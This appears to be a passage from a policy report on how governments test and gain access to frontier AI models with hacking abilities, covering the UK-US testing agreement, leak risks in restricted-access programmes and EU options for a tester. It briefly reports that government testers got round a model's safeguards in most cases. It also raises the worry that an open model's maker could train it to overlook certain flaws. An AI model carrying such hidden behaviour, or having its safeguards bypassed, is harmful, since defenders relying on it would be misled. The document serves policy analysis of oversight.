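On 1 April 2024 Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on testing AI models. Under it, AISI and its new American counterpart would develop common methods, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model, and explore exchanging staff. The two governments said they would seek similar partnerships with other countries. The memorandum set no penalty for a government that stopped cooperating.

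It also gave neither institute the right to test anything. In June 2024 Anthropic voluntarily let the British institute test the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and the British institute shared its results with the American one. In August the American institute signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models.

The institutes then jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They tested each model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. They published a joint report on Claude in November, four weeks after its release, and one on o1 in December, about two weeks after its release. The companies had seen the findings earlier, but customers had the models before they could read the results.

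The reports gave scores. American testers, for example, set o1 forty public hacking challenges, and it solved 45 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model tested. The testers also got round Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes warned that their time had been limited and that nobody should treat the results as a verdict on whether either model was safe. Outsiders could repeat the tests that used public challenges, but not those that used private ones written by the British institute.

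Each joint test needed the consent of both governments and the company, and any of them could refuse the next test. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute and asked it to help protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. The two bodies kept working together, for example on Kimi K3 in July 2026, but that was an open model, so they did not need its maker's agreement to test it.

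The memorandum helped little when the companies or the US government wanted to hold models back. In June 2024 British testers tested a new Claude model first and passed their results to Washington, but by September 2026 the White House reportedly wanted American testers to go first.

### How far the comparison with AI models holds

A restricted AI model differs from all three cases in how much its owner can take back after sharing it.

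| | Who admits a user | Penalty for breach | What the owner can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPP | Microsoft | Suspension or expulsion | Future warnings |
| Export controls | The exporting government, through licences | Prosecution, in Britain | Future exports |
| UK-US agreement | The two governments, if the developer agrees | None | Future cooperation |
| Restricted AI model | The developer, subject to US orders | Loss of access | All further use of the model, but not copied findings |

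When Microsoft expelled DPTech, the code was already public. Anthropic, by contrast, could stop everyone from using Mythos 5 when the US government restricted it in June 2026. After the Exchange attacks, some members gave Microsoft logs of their network activity, sometimes at Microsoft's request. Microsoft also considered adding watermarks, small hidden differences that would show whose copy had leaked. An AI developer would often have better evidence already, because it can record what each user asks the model to do, unless the user has negotiated a promise of no logging or runs the model on its own machines.

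None of this helps once a user has copied an exploit out of a session. Anthropic can close the account, but it cannot delete the exploit from the user's laptop or stop it from working. A member of Project Glasswing resembles a member of MAPP in this respect, but its secrets usually stay dangerous for longer. Microsoft tells MAPP members about a flaw when its patch is nearly ready, and gives experienced members five days' notice. A Glasswing member may find a flaw that nobody has started to fix, and Anthropic's rules for 2027 would normally give the product's maker 30 days to repair a critical one.

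The risk of a leak also grows with the number of members. MAPP had 81 in 2021. If each had a one in a thousand chance of leaking in any month, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8 per cent a month and 62 per cent a year. With 200 members, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after June 2026, the yearly figure would be 91 per cent. Careful selection may therefore not be enough in a large programme. A leak from Glasswing would probably reveal less than one from MAPP, however, because each Glasswing member mostly holds its own findings, while Microsoft sends the same details to many companies at once.

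AI developers could usefully ask public agencies Microsoft's question about legal duties. The NCSC would have to say whether GCHQ could keep a flaw secret if the NCSC found it with a model. ENISA works with the cyber agencies of 27 countries, and a developer would want to know which of them could see ENISA's findings.

The rule against companies that make attack tools would be a poor model, because AISI and its contractors write attacks as part of their work. A developer has to judge them by their purpose and controls, which is harder than checking what a company sells.

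## Who should have access, and who should decide: the arguments

Most European politicians who spoke about Mythos in 2026 wanted Europe to have access to it, but their reasons conflict. An agency that tests an American model may come to depend on the company that makes it, but if a law forces the company to hand the model over, the agency may lose the help of the company's engineers.

### Does every agency need its own tests?

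An agency that advises hospitals about a dangerous model has to know what the model can do. It can't rely solely on the developer's account, because the developer gains from a reputation for powerful models and has reasons to play down their dangers. The agency must therefore test the model itself. The British government reasoned similarly when it founded AISI, and the Irish NCSC took a similar view when it asked developers to give trusted government partners wider access.

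The conclusion goes further than the premises, because if the maker's claims are not enough, somebody independent has to test the model, but not every agency has to. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, notes that AISI published its results within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and that the British government wrote to business leaders two days later. Officials in Dublin and Athens could read the same results. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) itself relies on AISI's research for its account of how fast these abilities are growing. The Dutch research organisation TNO doubts that any single organisation can build all the expertise needed, which is a reason to divide the work.

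Relying on one tester has its own risks. AISI can share only what its arrangements with developers allow, and it had no chance to test Mythos 5.1 before release, so everyone who relied on it went without those test results too. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, make the same point about Germany, which, until its new institute is ready, will depend on what foreign partners choose to tell it. The Commission also wants some of this expertise inside the EU, because most leading third-party evaluators are based elsewhere.

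These replies justify a second or third good tester with its own agreements, but not 27. A model's score on a cyber range should be the same in Dublin as in London. Countries differ in how well their hospitals are protected, but an agency can learn a lot about that by searching the hospitals' systems with an ordinary model. A second European tester is also only a partial backup. It would have helped in April, when Anthropic chose AISI and left out the EU, but not in September, when no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

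### The risk of adding another user

Anthropic restricted Mythos because it feared what attackers would do with it, and the US government went much further in June. The argument for a small circle of users has three premises:

1. Every new holder adds some chance of theft, misuse or accident.
2. The harm could be severe, and nobody could undo it.
3. The benefit of adding the holder is too small to justify that risk.

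The first two are hard to dispute after the unauthorised access to Mythos in April and AISI's accident in July. Wider access could also help competitors copy the model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *Dependence Day?*, a paper by the French government's AI advisers, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, says Chinese laboratories almost certainly used this method to catch up with American models. Many supporters of European access accept that it needs conditions. Elena Kountoura, a Greek member of the European Parliament, said models with offensive cyber abilities must not be freely accessible without supervision.

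The best objection is to the third premise. Semafor put open Chinese models less than 12 months behind the best American ones, and AISI later estimated four to seven months. If attackers will soon have similar tools, a country without access loses its chance to prepare. ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The loss is smaller for software that everyone uses, which Glasswing members in America may fix for the whole world, than for something like a Slovenian tax system, which they have much less reason to examine.

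A rough calculation can compare the two risks. Suppose that open models catch up six months after a release, and that an agency has a one in a thousand chance each month of having the model stolen. The chance of a theft within the six months is about 0.6 per cent, and a theft would bring the danger forward by three months on average. Taking the chance of theft into account, the danger would arrive about half a day earlier on average, in exchange for up to six months of preparation. But the whole world would face the earlier danger, while one country or region would get most of the benefit. If a careless agency had a 5 per cent chance of a theft each month, the danger would arrive more than three weeks earlier on average.

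These probabilities are all invented, but they suggest that the agency's security matters more than its place in the order of access. The argument for limiting access to a small group is therefore a good reason to impose strict conditions on ENISA but little reason to exclude it. Anthropic also cannot easily argue that one more vetted public body would have been too many, since it added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June.

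### Access as a legal duty

Farrell thinks that a model like Mythos should be under public control, so that access does not depend on goodwill. He points out that EU law does not usually let companies decide alone whether to sell medicines, planes, chemicals or medical devices. He thinks Britain's system cannot provide public control because it relies entirely on developers' consent. The EU has the legal powers but fewer experts. He therefore proposes that the EU copy AISI's pay and fast recruitment, give its experts direct access to senior politicians, and use its powers under the AI Act. He would also have a later revision of the Act require companies to get authorisation before putting the most capable general-purpose models on the market.

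He wrote this in April. The June shutdown supported his premise that voluntary access is fragile, but he had not discussed the possibility that a company would be willing to provide access and its government would stop it.

The comparison with medicines is weak in one respect because a model, unlike a medicine, can harm Europeans even if regulators keep it off the European market. A criminal can use a model sold only in America to attack a hospital in Lyon. If authorisation took three months, European defenders might have to wait while American defenders patched their systems. The EU could reduce this problem by requiring authorisation only for general sale and letting approved defenders use the model earlier.

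A company can also avoid the AI Act by staying out of the European market. *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that the Act's duties begin when a company places a model on that market, so leaving Europe out was a rational choice. Farrell replies that the Act covers risks over a model's whole life, including training, if the company plans to sell it in the EU. That reply does not apply to a model the company never plans to sell there.

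The Commission may have a way round this for some models. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, so if the Commission formally evaluated Fable 5 and obtained it with the safeguards off, it could learn much of what it wanted to know about Mythos 5. It has not announced such an evaluation, and a company determined to avoid one could keep the underlying model off the European market. Anthropic would then give up European sales, so the threat of an evaluation is probably most useful against models that companies want to sell widely.

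A company compelled to hand over its model might also do no more than the law requires to explain how to get the best results from it. Pralle and colleagues describe a related worry in Germany, where developers might fear that anything they voluntarily share with the new institute will reach a regulator. German industry groups therefore want the institute kept apart from the enforcement bodies. If they are right, Farrell's combination could weaken the feature that made AISI successful, unless the testers and the enforcers work separately.

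No European law can override an American export order. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, distinguish regulating a technology from controlling the capability. Even if the Commission had held its enforcement powers in June, fining Anthropic for obeying its own government would not have restored access and would probably have left Europe with fewer models.

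The European Parliament and the Commission disagreed about how much more law the EU needed. In a committee debate on 6 May, members called the existing rules inadequate, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. On 19 May Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Green, told the full Parliament that Europe should use its market and regulatory power to get Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible". Virkkunen replied that EU law already provided the necessary framework and tools, but that she was willing to consider more (Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*).

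In July the Commission took a position between leaving access to companies' discretion and requiring them to grant it. It complained that companies do not explain how they choose users, and promised a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026 with criteria for granting access to public bodies, critical infrastructure and researchers. The Blueprint will not place new obligations on developers, but it should set out what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission will separately explore buying access jointly with member states.

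The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over US export controls before anyone loses access. This would address the cause of the June shutdown, which the AI Act cannot do. But Britain, a close ally with a respected tester, could not get an exemption that month, so it is hard to see why Washington would accept binding decisions from a working group.

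### Building or hosting European tools

Europe could try to own a model that Washington can't switch off. Several members of the European Parliament argued for this before the shutdown. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, wanted "equivalent firepower" to Mythos, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, wanted a defence "shield" built on European technology such as Mistral's. The liberal Renew Europe group called for a large language model that complies with EU law (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026, *EU must act on unprecedented Mythos threat*).

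*European Software and Cyber Dependencies*, a study for the European Parliament (Gineikyte-Kanclere, Eggert and Skiotyte, 2025), had already found that American companies dominate every major layer of software. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official who writes about digital sovereignty, sat on its advisory board, though he does not necessarily share its conclusions.

The danger of dependence is well established, but it is harder to show that Europe can build something good enough in time. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, told the Parliament that Europe had "a few months at most" to build its own systems. A commentary from the Brussels university VUB argues that the leading AI companies are pulling further ahead, because the best models help to develop their successors and attract the best researchers. It points out that even Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which have ample money, struggle to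 keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The Commission estimates that building Europe's own frontier AI would take "hundreds of billions" of euros, which public money can cover only in part. It expects to have put €200 million into AI for cyber security by the end of the EU's current budget. Even the lowest reading of its estimate, €200 billion, is a thousand times that amount. The Commission argues that failing to build may cost even more, and that this cost will grow each year as the gap in ability widens. It gives no figure for the cost of failing to build, and a widening gap would also make catching up more expensive.

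A European model might not end the dependence either. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* notes that planned European data centres would use chips and software from the American company Nvidia, under American legal control. The VUB commentary expresses doubt that a government which reserves the best AI for Americans would let foreigners buy the chips to build their own.

RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan, proposes a cheaper plan for Britain. Tuncdogan accepts that Britain cannot build everything and suggests that defenders use the best commercial models wherever the work is not too sensitive. For secret code and the plans of critical systems, they would run open or British models on machines they control. A platform under British control would send each task to a suitable model without letting any single supplier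 see all the work. It would also keep the logs and switch suppliers if one became unreliable.

He also proposes that organisations run both kinds of model and send sanitised comparisons to bodies such as the NCSC and AISI. If the British tools missed one type of flaw much more often, the government would know where to spend its money. This is a good idea because the government could start by measuring the gap with small tests, then decide whether it needs a model of its own.

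An agency can begin without a new model. CERT-EU has built its own AI system for penetration testing, and an agency that owns the software around a model can replace the model more easily. Owning that software partly addresses a warning from The Future Society, cited by The Innovator, that access deals can be "gifts" that slowly make Europe more dependent. An agency can accept such a deal if it has practised working without the model on offer.

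One difficulty with Tuncdogan's plan is that many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, but an agency would have to consider whether the model's maker had trained it to overlook certain flaws, and such training would be difficult to detect. The model would also be months behind the best closed ones, so it would be more useful for routine searches of secret code than for warning what the next model can do.

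In the long run, Europe may gain more security from other countries' dependence on it, though this would not help an agency that loses access in the near future. The German Marshall Fund notes that the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea control essential parts of chip production, and the VUB commentary favours this kind of mutual dependence over full sovereignty. In *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, Meyers (2026) makes the related criticism that the Commission concentrates on reducing risks when it should also promote European strengths.

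### Who should test for the EU?

The EU could let ENISA test frontier models, give the job to the AI Office with hired experts, or let national agencies test and pool their results.

| | ENISA | AI Office with experts | National agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A little over a hundred, with many other jobs | More than 125, but reportedly 36 for early enforcement | Varies; Germany's institute is new |
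| Pay and contracts | EU rules | EU rules; technology specialists can stay six years at most | Each country decides |
| Secrecy | Has to work with 27 countries | Developers may fear that it will use results against them | Some hold intelligence they cannot share |
| Independence | Cannot punish developers, but needs their consent | Can insist on access, but must check its experts' ties to developers | Governments may favour their own AI companies |

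Pay is a problem for all three. According to Farrell, AISI can offer technical experts about double normal civil service salaries because the government counts the cost as research and development within its capital budget. AISI also has a faster approval process for hiring. Pralle and colleagues put AISI's budget at £66 million a year and cite an industry estimate that pay for AI safety specialists has risen by 45 per cent since 2023. The AI Office offers technology specialists one-year contracts, renewable for up to six years in total. A good tester could earn more at Anthropic and would not have to leave after six years, when their experience would be most useful.

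The AI Office can hire outsiders for particular tests, and the EU has a €9 million tender for model evaluations. This avoids the salary rules, but the experience stays with the contractor.

ENISA has the right expertise and cannot fine anyone, so developers have less to fear from it. Groothuis wanted to turn it into a task force for AI and cyber security, but the Commission's plan gives it a more modest job. ENISA is building a secure platform with the Joint Research Centre, where participants will bring their own access to models, use their own tools and pay their own costs. ENISA should control who gets in and combine the results. The platform is mainly for learning how well models do defensive work. The Commission says this needs different skills from judging a model's risks, for which it plans a separate EU evaluation capacity in 2027.

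Germany shows both the promise and the difficulty of the national route. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute, and the government announced its launch in Berlin on 31 August. The institute has no regulatory role, but it began as a joint project of the BSI and the Federal Network Agency, which both have enforcement powers. Pralle and colleagues suggest making it a state-owned company, which could pay above public-sector scales and move money between years if parliament allowed it. The digital industry association Bitkom also wants higher salaries and an institute modelled closely on AISI, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI safety institute*.

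National agencies have begun to cooperate, but they have not agreed to pool access. In June Britain and Germany promised to share best practice on evaluating AI, align their research priorities and exchange expertise. The *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, does not commit either country to giving the other a model or its unpublished results. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, stressed that the cooperation respects the AI Office's powers.

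France and Germany announced their own partnership on 17 July. It covers AI development as well as safety and aims for a shared voice in the global market, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026). A French agency might therefore find it awkward to publish a bad result for Mistral. If 27 agencies each negotiated with Anthropic, most would probably wait a long time, and the company would have to secure 27 arrangements. Pooling works better if one body holds the access and the others lend it staff.

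ENISA is the best of the three to test models' hacking ability for now, if national agencies second experienced testers to it. It already has access to several models and does not threaten the companies that supply them. The AI Office could use its legal powers only if a developer refuses access or gives ENISA too weak a version. National agencies would still search their own governments' systems, because those searches involve secrets they might not want to send to ENISA.

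The main difficulty with this arrangement is deciding what ENISA tells the AI Office. Pralle and colleagues suggest that Germany's institute share only general findings with regulators, so that developers can speak freely. But if ENISA found a way round the safeguards of a model already on sale, and the developer did nothing, the AI Office would need specific details. ENISA and the developers could agree before testing on which findings ENISA must report and how long the developer has to fix them first.
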